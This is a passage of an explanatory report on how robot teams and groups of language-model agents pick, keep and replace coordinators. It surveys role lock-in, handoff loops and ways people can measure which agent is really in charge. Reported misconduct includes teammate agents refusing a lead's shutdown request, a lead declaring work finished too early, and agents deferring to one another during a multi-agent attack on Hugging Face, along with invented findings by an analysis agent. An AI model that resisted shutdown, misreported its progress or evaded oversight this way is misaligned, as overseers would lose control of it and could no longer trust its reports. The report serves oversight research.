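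The two robots' limits also have to fit together. If RED gave up only after 90 seconds, both would search for 25 seconds.

A failing robot cannot keep a job by announcing it repeatedly, because each teammate can reset GREEN's motivation for that job only once. But as Parker's formula is written, GREEN's patience with RED is not renewed after it runs out. If GREEN later gave up the search and RED resumed it, GREEN's motivation would rise at the high rate from the start, and GREEN could take the search back after 12.5 seconds. The rule that protects the team from a persistent failure therefore also makes later swaps easier.

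Parker warns that robots with very short time limits "thrash" between jobs, while very long limits waste time. Parker found suitable limits without much trouble. Some problems were unrelated to the limits. Two robots occasionally mistook each other's grippers for pucks and grabbed each other. At other times, a robot trying to approach a puck followed another robot instead, usually away from the pucks.

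Parker also proved that, under certain conditions, a team either completes its mission or suffers a robot failure. Each job must be one that some robot can do, and a robot that works on a job for long enough must make progress on it unless the robot has failed. The robots must also not create extra work for one another. That condition would be hard to guarantee for the coding agents, because A and B could keep reversing each other's decisions on how to store prices.

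### When taking over saves time

Even a faster robot may not save time by taking over. In another of Parker's examples, one robot needs 75 time units for a job and another needs 100. The slow robot is doing the last job when the fast one becomes free. Parker compares three rules:

- **Quick takeover.** The fast robot steps in after 75 units, the time it would have needed itself, and the slow robot stops.
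- **Overlap.** The fast robot steps in after 75 units, but the slow one carries on until it has had its usual 100.
- **Patience.** The fast robot waits until the slow one has had its usual 100 units.

The result depends on whether the fast robot can continue from where the slow one stopped. The table gives the time until the job is finished and, in brackets, the total working time of both robots. It assumes that two robots on the same job don't speed each other up.

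| Rule | Fast robot can continue the work | Fast robot must start again |
|---|---|---|
| Quick takeover | 94 (94) | 150 (150) |
| Overlap | 94 (113) | 100 (125) |
| Patience | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |

With a quick takeover, the team saves 6 units if the fast robot can continue the slow robot's work and loses 50 if it has to start again. Starting again is worthwhile only if the slow robot needs more than twice as long as the fast one, or longer still if the fast robot has to travel. Whether a new coordinator can continue its predecessor's work or has to start again may depend on the predecessor's notes.

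Parker's simulations, with 2 to 20 robots and 1 to 40 jobs, showed a similar pattern. When missions had a moderate number of jobs per robot, quick takeovers worked well if robots could continue one another's work. If they had to start a job over, quick takeovers were better only when the robots differed greatly in speed. When there were plenty of jobs that nobody had started, a free robot did better by starting one of those than by redoing a slower teammate's work.

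### When practice turns into lock-in

In an extended version of ALLIANCE, the robots learn which of them is good at what. For each job it can do, a robot records how long its teammates took on about their last five attempts. A failed attempt counts as longer than it was, so a robot that keeps failing becomes slower to choose that job again. Without this rule, a robot with a broken gripper could keep trying to move pucks forever and neglect other jobs it could still do.

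Relying on records can also keep a capable robot out of a role. If RED always searches because it has the best record, nobody will notice that GREEN's sensors have been repaired. Parker's solution is a boredom counter that rises while a robot is idle. Once the counter passes a limit, the robot stops leaving jobs to teammates with better records and takes one itself.

A simpler model of specialisation comes from research on insects. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg described it in 1998, and robot designers have used similar rules. Each insect or robot has a response threshold θ for a job and starts it with probability

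$$P = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \theta^2},$$

where *s* measures how urgently the job needs doing. The threshold falls each time the robot does the job and rises when it does something else.

Suppose robots A and B both have a threshold of 10, and *s* is also 10, so each has a 50 percent chance of responding. By luck, A does the job in the first five rounds and B does not. If thresholds change by one per round, A's is now 5 and B's is 15, so A responds 80 percent of the time and B only 31 percent. This split can save time, since A stays near the work and the two no longer compete for it.

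But A's threshold falls whether or not A does the job well. If A's gripper wears out and A stops working, the job becomes more urgent. Once *s* reaches 30, B has an 80 percent chance of responding and will probably take over. If A instead works badly but does just enough to keep *s* at 10, B's chance of responding stays low and keeps falling as A gets more practice. The team is then locked in to A, even if B would do the job much better. Parker's records reduce this risk because they include how long the work takes, as well as who has done it before.

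### Replacing the head of a robot hierarchy

In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) developed robot groups with a coordinator, which they call the brain. Each group is organized as a tree with the brain at the top. Sensor information travels up the tree and instructions travel down, and each robot communicates only with those directly above and below it.

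Every robot starts as the brain of a group of one. When two groups meet, their brains compare group sizes, randomly assigned ranks, or both, and the brain with the lower value becomes a subordinate. Neither value measures how well a brain leads. If size decides, a poor brain with 20 robots will absorb a good one with five, and then have an even larger group for the next comparison.

A robot that changes groups could easily change straight back, because its old group is still nearby and recruiting. To prevent this, it ignores its old group for one time step per level of the branch it brings along. With a five-level branch, it waits five steps, or one second in the simulator. News of the change takes about that long to reach the bottom of the branch, so this cool-down depends on communication speed, unlike one based on switching costs.

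If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and keeps the same goals and target structure. All the robots run the same program, so this handover is much easier than one between language-model agents with different histories.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on up to 12 real robots, a mix of drones and small ground vehicles, and up to 250 simulated ones. They demonstrated the replacement of a failed brain with real robots and also ran these tests:

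| Test | Robots | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent failures | real | 5 | the robots that were still connected continued the mission |
| Each robot has a one-third chance of failing | 65 simulated | 50 | the available robots reorganised in every trial |
| Each robot has a two-thirds chance of failing | 65 simulated | 50 | the available robots reorganised in every trial |
| All robots lose vision or communication for up to 30 seconds | 65 simulated | 50 for each type and length of failure | the group recovered and left at most three robots behind |

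The ground vehicles had no sensors of their own for these missions, so they relied on the drones. When a real drone failed, some of the vehicles below it in the hierarchy lost contact with the group. A new brain can therefore restore the hierarchy without restoring everything the group could do before. Groups of up to 125 simulated robots always formed within the time limit, but about 20 percent of trials with 220 to 250 robots exceeded it.

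The brain can also change when nothing has failed. In one mission, the robots came to a wall with two openings and voted on which was larger. The first robot to propose the winning opening became the new brain. The robots picked the larger opening in all five real trials and all 50 simulated ones. This rule gives the role to a robot with useful local information, although the tests don't show whether the old brain would have done worse.

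All the failure tests involved robots that stopped or temporarily lost vision or communication. Zhu and colleagues did not test a brain that kept working but sent the group in the wrong direction, which would be a harder case.

### Lock-in to a leader or to a choice

A group can also keep going in the wrong direction when its leader is not the cause. Suppose the coding agents replace B with A as coordinator, but every file already stores prices as decimals and the other agents keep writing new code to match. The group is still locked in to B's choice of decimals, but this is not role lock-in because the coordinator has changed.

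A group of robots can keep to one direction without a leader. Dizenhaus, De Simone and Patterson (2025), in *Anonymous leadership and stochastic resonance in collectives of self-propelled robots*, programmed 19 Kilobots, robots about three centimetres wide, to turn either clockwise or anticlockwise. Once per second, each robot compared its direction with two messages from its neighbours. It reversed if both reported the opposite direction, and otherwise reversed at random with a small probability *p*. At *p* = 2 percent, the group kept turning clockwise for almost all of the hour-long run.

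The researchers then added a leader that ignored the others and reversed direction every 30, 100 or 300 seconds. It was anonymous, so its messages carried no more weight than anyone else's. At *p* = 2 percent, it had negligible influence. At 8 and 14 percent, the group followed it to some extent, while at 20 percent, random reversals mostly masked its influence. In longer simulations, the leader had the most influence when it reversed as often as the group would have on its own.

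The rule may explain why a strongly organised group barely reacts. A robot usually needs to hear from two neighbours going the other way before it reverses, so the leader needs a second robot that happens to be going the same way. At *p* = 2 percent, only about one robot in the group reverses at random every two to three seconds, and it usually turns back a second later. At 8 percent, about three reverse at random every two seconds.

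In the strongly organised group, replacing this leader with another of the same kind would have made little difference. A person who steers a swarm through one ordinary-looking robot could have the same problem. The group's persistence did no harm here, because neither direction was better. To show harmful lock-in, an experiment has to introduce a better option after the group has settled.

Talamali, Saha, Marshall and Reina (2021) used simulations and 50 Kilobots to study how robot swarms agree on the best available site. When a better site appeared later, swarms with a shorter communication range adapted better than those with a longer range. At first, only a few robots know about the new site. If they are in contact with many robots that still favour the old one, they are likely to switch back before they can persuade anyone. With fewer contacts, a small group has more time to build support.

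Parker recommends that robots frequently send messages about who is doing which job, because robots that don't know may duplicate one another's work. Messages about which option is best, however, can spread an outdated opinion. A group of agents could share its work assignments widely and still let a few members examine an alternative before they hear what the majority thinks.

Honeybees have a more direct way to break a commitment. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts visit possible sites and dance to recruit others to the ones they favour. Seeley and colleagues reported in 2012 that scouts also give stop signals, short buzzes delivered with a butt of the head, to bees dancing for a different site. The signals make those bees more likely to stop dancing. In the researchers' model, this helps a swarm choose between two equally good sites when it might otherwise remain deadlocked.

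Stop signals can also protect a majority. Suppose 90 percent of the dancing scouts favour an old site and 10 percent favour a better new one. If every scout gives stop signals at the same rate and meets others at random, each supporter of the new site receives nine times as many as each supporter of the old one. For the new site to win, its supporters would have to signal more often, recruit faster or be harder to stop. A group of agents using this method could let a member pause the current plan only if it had new evidence against the plan, so that the majority could not silence the minority just by outnumbering it.

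## Fixed and changeable coordinators in language-model agent software

Software for building groups of language-model agents has few of the rules that databases and robot teams use to change leaders. Usually the agent that the developer puts in charge either keeps the role for the whole run or decides when to pass it on. The documentation of the five systems below describes no elections.

### Who is in charge, and for how long

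Some systems keep the same coordinator throughout. In Claude Code, for example, the lead cannot transfer its role. In Magentic, a design for open-ended tasks in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer names a manager agent, which decides which agent works next. LangChain's LangGraph offers a similar pattern, in which a supervisor agent controls all communication and delegation, according to the company's *multi agent prebuilts*.

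Other systems let control move between agents. In LangGraph's swarm pattern, the active agent can hand control to another agent with different skills. Strands Agents' *Swarm Multi-Agent Pattern* describes a similar design. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* covers both changeable and fixed coordinators. A specialist takes over the conversation in a handoff, while a manager using "agents as tools" calls on specialists but stays responsible for the answer.

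| System | Who starts in charge | How long it stays | Who can change it during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent teams | the main session | until the session ends | nobody |
| Microsoft Magentic | the manager the developer names | the whole run | no method described |
| LangGraph supervisor | the supervisor | the whole run | no method described |
| LangGraph swarm | the default agent the developer names | until it hands off, even across several user messages | the active agent |
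| OpenAI handoffs | the agent the developer starts with | until it hands off | the active agent, within the developer's list |
| OpenAI agents as tools | the manager | the whole run | no method described |
| Strands swarm | the first agent in the list, unless the developer names another | until it hands off or reaches a limit | the active agent |

The active agent in a swarm is a coordinator only in the narrow sense that it does the current piece of work and then chooses which agent does the next one. But only the active agent can hand over control, so the group can become locked in to one agent even without a commitment period. Suppose a customer asks an online shop about a refund, and a LangGraph swarm passes the question to its refund agent. The next day, the customer asks about a late delivery. The software sends this message to the refund agent because it was the last one active. If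 the refund agent tries to answer instead of handing off, the delivery agent never receives the question.

In OpenAI's example code, a triage agent can pass a customer to a billing agent or a refund agent, but neither can pass the customer on. If the triage agent picks the wrong one, that agent keeps the conversation for the rest of the run unless the developer has added a way back.

The lead in Claude Code keeps its role for longer than any of these agents. A user can switch the lead to a different model, but the role stays with the same session. Only the lead can add teammates, but its power over them is limited. Teammates can pick up unassigned tasks from a shared list, message one another, and refuse the lead's request to shut down. When a teammate has to submit a plan before starting work, the software approves it in the lead's name without the lead reviewing it. Anthropic warns that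 the lead sometimes does the work itself instead of waiting for the others, or declares the job finished too early.

### A new plan from the same manager

When work stalls, Magentic changes the plan but not the coordinator. After each round, the manager records whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. If the number of consecutive rounds without progress exceeds a limit, the manager starts over with a new plan. Microsoft (2026) describes the limits as guardrails that the developer sets, with everything else left to the manager.

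The example settings allow ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. Suppose B manages the coding task from the first section and no round makes progress. The fourth and eighth failed rounds each trigger a new plan, and the run ends after round ten with B still in charge.

If B is merely bad, the counter may never go up, because finishing four pieces of work per round instead of ten is still progress. After ten rounds, the group has finished 40 pieces instead of 100, with no new plan. The same gap lets a fail-slow database leader keep its role by sending heartbeats. The manager also judges whether the group is making progress, so an overly optimistic manager could prevent a reset even when work has stopped.

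A new plan is often the right first step because it keeps the manager's knowledge of the task and avoids a handover. It may be enough if the old plan relied on a wrong assumption. If the new plan fails in the same way, the manager is more likely to be the cause, although the task may be impossible. Microsoft lets developers write their own manager, so a developer could write one that changes the plan at the first reset and also brings in a different model at the second. However, the company notes that Magentic is untested outside the team of four specialised agents it comes from.

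Conversely, control can pass to a new agent that continues the old plan but loses part of it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied conditions that had to hold before an agent could act. The first agent had identified each condition correctly, and the study varied only what the next agent received. When the handoff carried the conditions in the task's recorded state, all of them survived. When the handoff summarized the conditions or put them into a new plan, firm requirements often became caveats that the next agent could mention and then ignore.

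In the coding task, A might rule that nobody may connect to the real payment account until the refund test passes. After a handoff, B might read that the test is unfinished but not see the rule. The risk of losing the rule grows with each handoff. If each handoff had a 90 percent chance of preserving it, the rule would have a 59 percent chance of lasting through five handoffs and a 12 percent chance of lasting through 20.

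The Python version of Strands protects against this better than the TypeScript version. In the Python version, each new agent receives the original task, the list of previous agents and the knowledge they have shared. In the TypeScript version, it receives only the last agent's message and any data that agent attached, so a rule that one agent leaves out may be permanently lost.

### Handing a task back and forth

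When no rule holds the role in place, agents can also pass control around without getting anything done. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes "oscillating handoffs", in which two agents keep handing a task to each other, each waiting for the other to confirm it. The paper says this gets worse as groups grow. The account comes from its review of earlier work, and the paper does not measure how often these handoffs happen.

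Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for a broader problem, loops that could keep calling a model with no reliable limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. Fourteen of the loops were conversations between agents with no limit on turns, and these appeared in 13 projects, or 0.2 percent of those searched. Their scanner missed at least seven other loops, so the true number is higher. They examined code, not running agents, so the study doesn't show how often such conversations actually continue without end. Not all of these cases would involve a change of coordinator, because two agents can also talk forever under the same one.

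Most frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, but the limit has to cover the whole loop. If each agent may take ten steps per turn but the number of turns is unlimited, two agents can continue indefinitely. Hou and colleagues found a real loop and an effective limit in all six of their false alarms, which suggests that detecting whether a limit works is difficult even with a specialised tool.

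By default, the Python version of Strands Agents stops a run after 20 handoffs or 15 minutes. The TypeScript version has no default limit and only prints a warning if the developer sets none. The Python version can also detect repeated handoffs, but this is off by default. In Strands' example, the last eight turns must include at least three different agents. This check would detect two agents passing a task back and forth after eight turns, but it would never detect three agents passing it around in a circle.

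These limits save money, but they end the run without settling who should have the task. A minimum time in control would slow the exchange without resolving it either. It might be better to let an agent hand a task back only if it adds something new, such as a test result or a reason it cannot do the work. In the example from Chopra and colleagues, neither agent has anything to add, so one of them would have to start the work.

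In a separate experiment, Chopra and colleagues measured oscillation in orders rather than roles. Agents ran a supply chain in which customer demand suddenly doubled. When they shared their orders and reasons, orders swung up and down for more than ten rounds. When they also shared how their orders would change under other conditions, the chain settled within three or four rounds, and its total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model, and each setup had only three to five trials. Agents could share similar information about handoffs, for example by stating in advance what would make them return a task.

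Fixing an agent's role in software doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents with different roles, mostly in commercial settings. In up to 70 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, an agent dropped its role and began to mirror its partner. This tended to happen after seven or more turns. A structured response format reduced the rate to 9 percent. If a coordinator drifted this way, the software would still list it as coordinator, but no agent would be coordinating the group.

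### Groups that work without a coordinator

How much any of this matters depends on how much a coordinator contributes. Dochkina's 14 percent advantage for agents that choose their own roles comes from one part of the 25,000-task study. Groups of 16 agents worked on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. In one version, a coordinator assigned the roles and the agents then worked at the same time. In the other, they worked in a fixed order, and each saw what the earlier ones had finished before choosing a role or sitting out. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the results:

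| Model | Central coordinator | Fixed order, self-chosen roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.875 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.738 | 0.829 | +12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.713 | 0.800 | +12.2% |

The scores combine four ratings of up to four points each. For Claude, they correspond to about 12.3 and 14.0 points out of 16.

Dochkina concludes that only strong models can organise themselves, but bases this on a different test, with eight agents and no fixed order. Claude scored slightly higher when the agents were free to choose roles than when their roles were fixed (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). Yet GLM-5 also did better without a coordinator in the table above, and so did GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, in an early trial with eight agents (0.724 against 0.640). None of the four models did better with a coordinator. The weaker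 models may have needed some structure, but a fixed order seems to have been enough.

The advantage may also come from seeing finished work rather than from the lack of a coordinator. A coordinator that assigned one job at a time, after reading the results so far, might have done just as well. The fixed order is slow. If each step took a minute, 16 agents working in turn would need 16 minutes, while the coordinated group would need two. The tasks were artificial, and Dochkina acknowledges that a model acting as judge may prefer longer answers.

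The study also removed a "hub" agent from groups of 32, and quality recovered within one round. This is weak evidence about the effect of losing a coordinator, because every agent in those groups was linked to every other, so the hub had no special position.

Having a "CEO" did not lead to better games in Anthropic's game-building experiment either, but all the games were so bad that a modest benefit would have been hard to notice. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Groups without a CEO received either a list of teams to form or just an instruction to form teams. Anthropic reports its measures of teamwork only as averages over these three setups.

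The choice of model mattered much more. With 80 agents, groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 groups shared files and still merged most changes. Resolving conflicts between changes is part of a coordinator's work, so a group may need less coordination as its models improve.

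### When a leader helps a team correct a mistake

Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, tested when leadership helps. Three agents running on the same model first answered a question independently, and their majority answer was the baseline. Teams then discussed the question, either without a leader or under one of three styles of leadership. The first style accepted answers or asked for revisions. The second set a shared goal and had the agents explore different lines of reasoning. The third, "situational" leadership, reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed.

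Across three models and four sets of tasks, only two of 36 comparisons between a leadership style and the first vote showed a significant gain, both when Llama 4 Scout judged social behaviour. Situational leadership raised accuracy there from 42.7 to 51.3 percent, and the shared goal raised it to 48.3 percent. Only situational leadership was significantly better than discussion without a leader, which reached 43.3 percent.

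A leader can correct a wrong majority or talk a correct one out of its answer. If *w* is the share of questions on which the first majority is wrong, the gain over the first vote is

$$w \times \text{recovery} - (1-w) \times \text{breakage},$$

where recovery is the share of wrong majorities that the team corrects, and breakage is the share of correct ones that it spoils. For Llama on the social questions, *w* was 57.3 percent, recovery 28.5 percent and breakage about 18 percent. The team therefore corrected about 16 percent of all its answers and spoiled about 8 percent.

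Across all the main tests, situational leadership corrected 14.0 percent of wrong majorities and spoiled 4.1 percent of correct ones. At those rates, it raises accuracy only if the first majority is wrong more than about 23 percent of the time. Even then, a leader is useful only if the team would not have corrected itself anyway:

| Task and model | First majority wrong | Corrected without a leader | Corrected with situational leadership | Change in accuracy from adding the leader |
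|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, Llama 4 Scout | 57% | 4% | 28% | +8.0 points |
| Social questions, Gemma 4 31B | 61% | 2% | 4% | −0.3 points |
| Hard maths, Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 41% | 28% | −5.6 points |
| Hard maths, Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 76% | 39% | −8.8 points |

On the maths problems, agents often found their own mistakes when they kept talking, but the leader's rules sometimes ended the discussion too soon. On the social questions, Gemma could not correct its mistakes with or without a leader.

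These leaders were control rules rather than elected agents. Kwak also tested something closer to an ordinary coordinator, a language model that guided the team with free-form messages. With Gemma, it reduced accuracy on all four task sets, by 5.7 to 8.3 points compared with the first vote. In the one case where situational leadership had clearly helped, the free-form coordinator scored 6.0 points lower. A rule that reopened discussions at random moments also did worse than situational leadership, so the timing seems to matter.

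The evidence for a benefit comes from one model on one kind of task, and Kwak presents the explanation as a hypothesis. The teams answered short questions, with the same information given to every agent and no work to divide. The results therefore apply to settling disagreements but not to the rest of a coordinator's job.

### Removing the role instead of the coordinator

If a coordinator adds little, a group that wants to get rid of a bad one may do better to remove the role than to look for a successor. Let *a* be the output per round under the best replacement and *n* the output without a coordinator. Replacing the coordinator loses *c* pieces of work and removing the role loses *d*. With *r* rounds left, removing the role is better if

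$$(a-n)\,r < c-d.$$

In the coding task, the group finishes ten pieces per round under A, and replacing B with A loses five pieces. Suppose the group would finish nine per round without a coordinator, and removing the role would lose only one piece. With eight rounds left, replacing B is better, by 75 pieces to 71. With three rounds left, removing the role is better, by 26 pieces to 25, because the extra piece per round under A doesn't make up for the four more pieces lost in the handover. If the group worked better without a coordinator, as in Dochkina's tests, removing the role would be better for any number of remaining rounds, as long as it lost no more work than replacing B would.

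A group could lose more by going without a coordinator than by replacing B. If only B knows the reasons for the group's design decisions, a successor has to learn them once, but without a coordinator every member has to learn them. The choice of coordinator can also matter a great deal. In the Hierarchical Game, Qwen workers earned about 15 percent more under Grok than under GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues' study of emergent leaders provides some evidence against having a coordinator, since runs with a leader did worse, although the leaders may not have been the cause.

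Removing the coordinator role also changes how a group fails. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found a strong association between a group's structure and its typical errors. Facts get lost when agents pass work down a chain, while agents who share a board can misinterpret what earlier writers meant. A group that replaces its coordinator with a shared board would therefore need to record both its decisions and the reasons for them.

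A group can remove only part of the coordinator's role. In another experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws. No agent assigned the work. The agents chose their own tasks and reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum, but a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently in assigned areas found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those assigned areas. Within them, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

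Ordinary software can also do part of the job. In Claude Code, a task on the shared list can depend on another, and no agent can claim it until the other is complete. Such a list would have stopped B from having the payment code written before the database table, if somebody had recorded the dependency.

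## How people can tell which agent is in charge

To replace a bad coordinator or remove the role, people have to know which agent the others follow. It may not be the agent with the title, because a title only records what a developer or an election decided. The leader-election test in *AgentsNet*, for example, does not check whether the other agents would do what the winner asks.

Agents may come to consult whichever agent has a larger budget or better notes, regardless of who holds the title. Training may also contribute. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that OpenAI partly blames "subagent training", in which agents learn to work under an orchestrator, for the way its agents deferred to one another in July 2026.

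Anderson also warns that many methods for monitoring single agents do not extend to groups. Someone who reads only the coordinator's log would see it assigning work but might not notice that the other agents were ignoring it.

### Measuring influence in a group of six

Suppose six agents, A to F, are adding refunds to the online shop and have elected B as coordinator. Their log for one day contains ten assignments:

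| No. | From | To | Assignment | Part of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | create the database table | – | done |
| 2 | B | C | write the payment code | – | ignored |
| 3 | E | C | write a refund test | – | done |
| 4 | E | D | connect to the payment company | – | done |
| 5 | D | F | build a fake payment server for testing | 4 | done |
| 6 | B | D | build the customer page | – | ignored |
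| 7 | F | A | add test orders to the table | 5 | done |
| 8 | B | F | write a progress report | – | done |
| 9 | B | C | build the customer page | – | ignored |
| 10 | E | B | postpone the customer page | – | done |

The simplest measure is an agent's share of all assignments issued. By this measure B seems to be in charge, because it issued five of the ten, but the others carried out only two of those five and all three of E's. If agent *i* issued *a<sub>i</sub>* assignments and the recipients accepted *y<sub>i</sub>* of them, its acceptance rate is *y<sub>i</sub>*/*a<sub>i</sub>*, and its share of all accepted work is *y<sub>i</sub>* divided by the total number of assignments accepted across the group.

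Another measure is the depth of an agent's delegation tree, which is the length of the longest chain of assignments that starts with that agent. E asked D to connect to the payment company, D asked F for a test server, and F asked A for test orders, so E's tree is three levels deep. An agent's reach is the number of agents that accepted work through such chains.

| Agent | Share issued | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted work | Tree depth | Agents reached |
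|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (elected) | 50% | 40% | 29% | 1 | 2 |
| E | 30% | 100% | 43% | 3 | 5 |
| D | 10% | 100% | 14% | 2 | 2 |
| F | 10% | 100% | 14% | 1 | 1 |

E ranks first on every measure except the number of assignments issued. The "part of" column is essential for the tree because B also gave F a job, and without the column readers could easily assume that F's request to A was part of that job.

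Message centrality measures how much of a group's communication involves a given agent. If *w<sub>ji</sub>* is the number of messages from agent *j* to agent *i*, the incoming and outgoing totals are

$$\text{in}_i = \sum_j w_{ji}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}.$$

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* adds up these totals for all agents of the same type. Faulkner and colleagues counted references instead of messages, adding one point to the link between two agents whenever one named the other in the discussion or nominated it as the next speaker. References are easy to count, but a complaint about an agent counts as much as a request for its advice.

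Suppose B receives 12 messages during the day and E receives 11. B looks slightly more central, but only two of its messages are requests for a decision about what to do next, compared with nine of E's. B's other ten are routine progress reports.

Faulkner and colleagues also used the Gini index, which measures how unequally a group divides something. For six agents, it runs from 0, if all have the same amount, to 0.83, if one has everything. The index for accepted assignments in the log is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if B and E swapped totals, so it can show that influence has become concentrated but not which agent has it.

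With only ten assignments, one more refusal could change these figures a lot. Conflicting instructions may be better evidence of who is in charge. B twice tried to get the customer page built, but complied when E told it to postpone the work. That exchange is stronger evidence than the number of messages either agent received.

Acceptance can also overstate influence, because C might have written the refund test anyway. Wijk and colleagues came closer to measuring influence in their study of the July 2026 message board. They had a model rate how much each message changed what its reader did, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then squared the rating, so a message that completely redirected an agent counted as much as 25 messages that barely affected their readers. They used these scores to compare projects, but a similar score could rank agents. If B's two accepted assignments were each rated 2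 and E's three were each rated 4, B would have 8 points and E would have 48.

### Reconstructing a hierarchy from transcripts

The message board had no elected coordinator and no column linking one assignment to another, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the hierarchy. OpenAI gave them a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

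At first they had far fewer transcripts, about 285 by their second visit to OpenAI. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later traced three more using the same transcripts. On the third visit, with the larger set, an AI system traced 99 of 100 newly sampled messages to an agent, 93 of them to the exact action.

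The word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was an agent's name, and it usually referred to the successor that had sent hundreds of assignments. The investigators didn't learn this until their third visit. Because of the missing transcripts, they had thought it was a phase of some large project.

The investigators also had to work out which messages were assignments. Simple text rules sorted messages by their opening letters, such as "ASSIGN" or "CLAIM", but these rules would have filed one of the successor's assignments under information-sharing because it began with the code for a reply. To take context into account, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through every transcript in stretches. In each stretch, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and reacted to, and labelled each message as an assignment,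 a question, a file and so on.

Matching what one agent wrote with what another read showed who had influenced whom. The resulting database held about 110,000 messages, more than the board did, probably largely because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

The order of events matters too, because an assignment can only have caused work that came after it. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the time. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

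Finally, the investigators measured the successor's reach by tracing 30 randomly chosen agents' assignments back through the agents that had passed them on.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The estimate that the successor sent about 10 percent of all assignments is less reliable than it looks, because it divides two counts that came from different methods of recognising an assignment. Suppose the successor sent 100 out of 1,000 assignments, or 10 percent. If one method recognised 90 percent of the successor's assignments and the other recognised 60 percent of the whole group's, the estimate would be 90 out of 600, or 15 percent.

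Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely heavily on AI for the analysis. Their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too much to check thoroughly. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the group seem better coordinated than it was. The researchers ran a separate search for team structures but did not have time to use much of what it found.

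They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, which raises doubts about using it as the investigator. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

The data also had gaps. The investigators believe they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. Some of the agents' records were unreliable, so operators should keep audit logs where agents cannot write to them.

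Learning this much in six days was still impressive, but it used about $400,000 of computing credits. In the group of six, people can answer the same question from the "part of" column almost for free. Operators who want to know which agent is in charge should therefore record these "part of" links while the agents work.

### What to record about an elected role

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log captures a decision spread across several agents, so people have to combine evidence from all the agents. Its proposed method for tracing decisions between agents has no formal specification yet. A simpler way to start linking the logs would be to give every assignment and every term an ID number that all the logs use.

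A record of an elected role could contain:

| Entry | What people can check with it |
|---|---|
| candidates, and agents that declined to stand | whether the incumbent had any competition |
| votes | how broad the support was, and whether challengers split the vote |
| reasons that voters gave | whether they judged the candidates' work or something else |
| start and planned end of the term | whether the coordinator has stayed too long |
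| handover notes, open tasks and access rights | whether a successor could take over |
| missed or postponed reviews, and who postponed them | whether the coordinator is avoiding a vote |

Voters' reasons matter because a vote count doesn't show when an agent voted for a bad reason. In the election transcripts of *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, one agent backed Agent 2 to create a united GPT front, while another objected that Agent 2 was appealing to "lineage". The count would show only that Agent 2 had gained a vote. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but if every voter cites the candidate's model family and none mentions its work, something has probably gone wrong. People can keep the votes secret from the agents and still read them.

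*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording transfers of authority and an AI system's declared and observed roles. The paper is about people working with AI, but comparing declared and observed roles would also help with groups of agents. In the example, B is the declared coordinator, but E is the agent observed coordinating.

Suppose the log above comes from B's third term, and the full record looks like this:

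| Term | Candidates | Votes for B | Work finished per round | B's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, E | 3 of 6 | 20 pieces | 90% |
| 2 | A, B | 4 of 6 | 17 pieces | 70% |
| 3 | B | 6 of 6 | 12 pieces | 40% |
| 4 | review missed | no vote | 11 pieces | 35% |

The table suggests role lock-in, even though B's votes rose with every election. B won its third term unopposed while output was falling, then stayed on without a vote. Other warning signs would be handover notes that nobody has updated for a long time, or output that recovers whenever another agent fills in for B.

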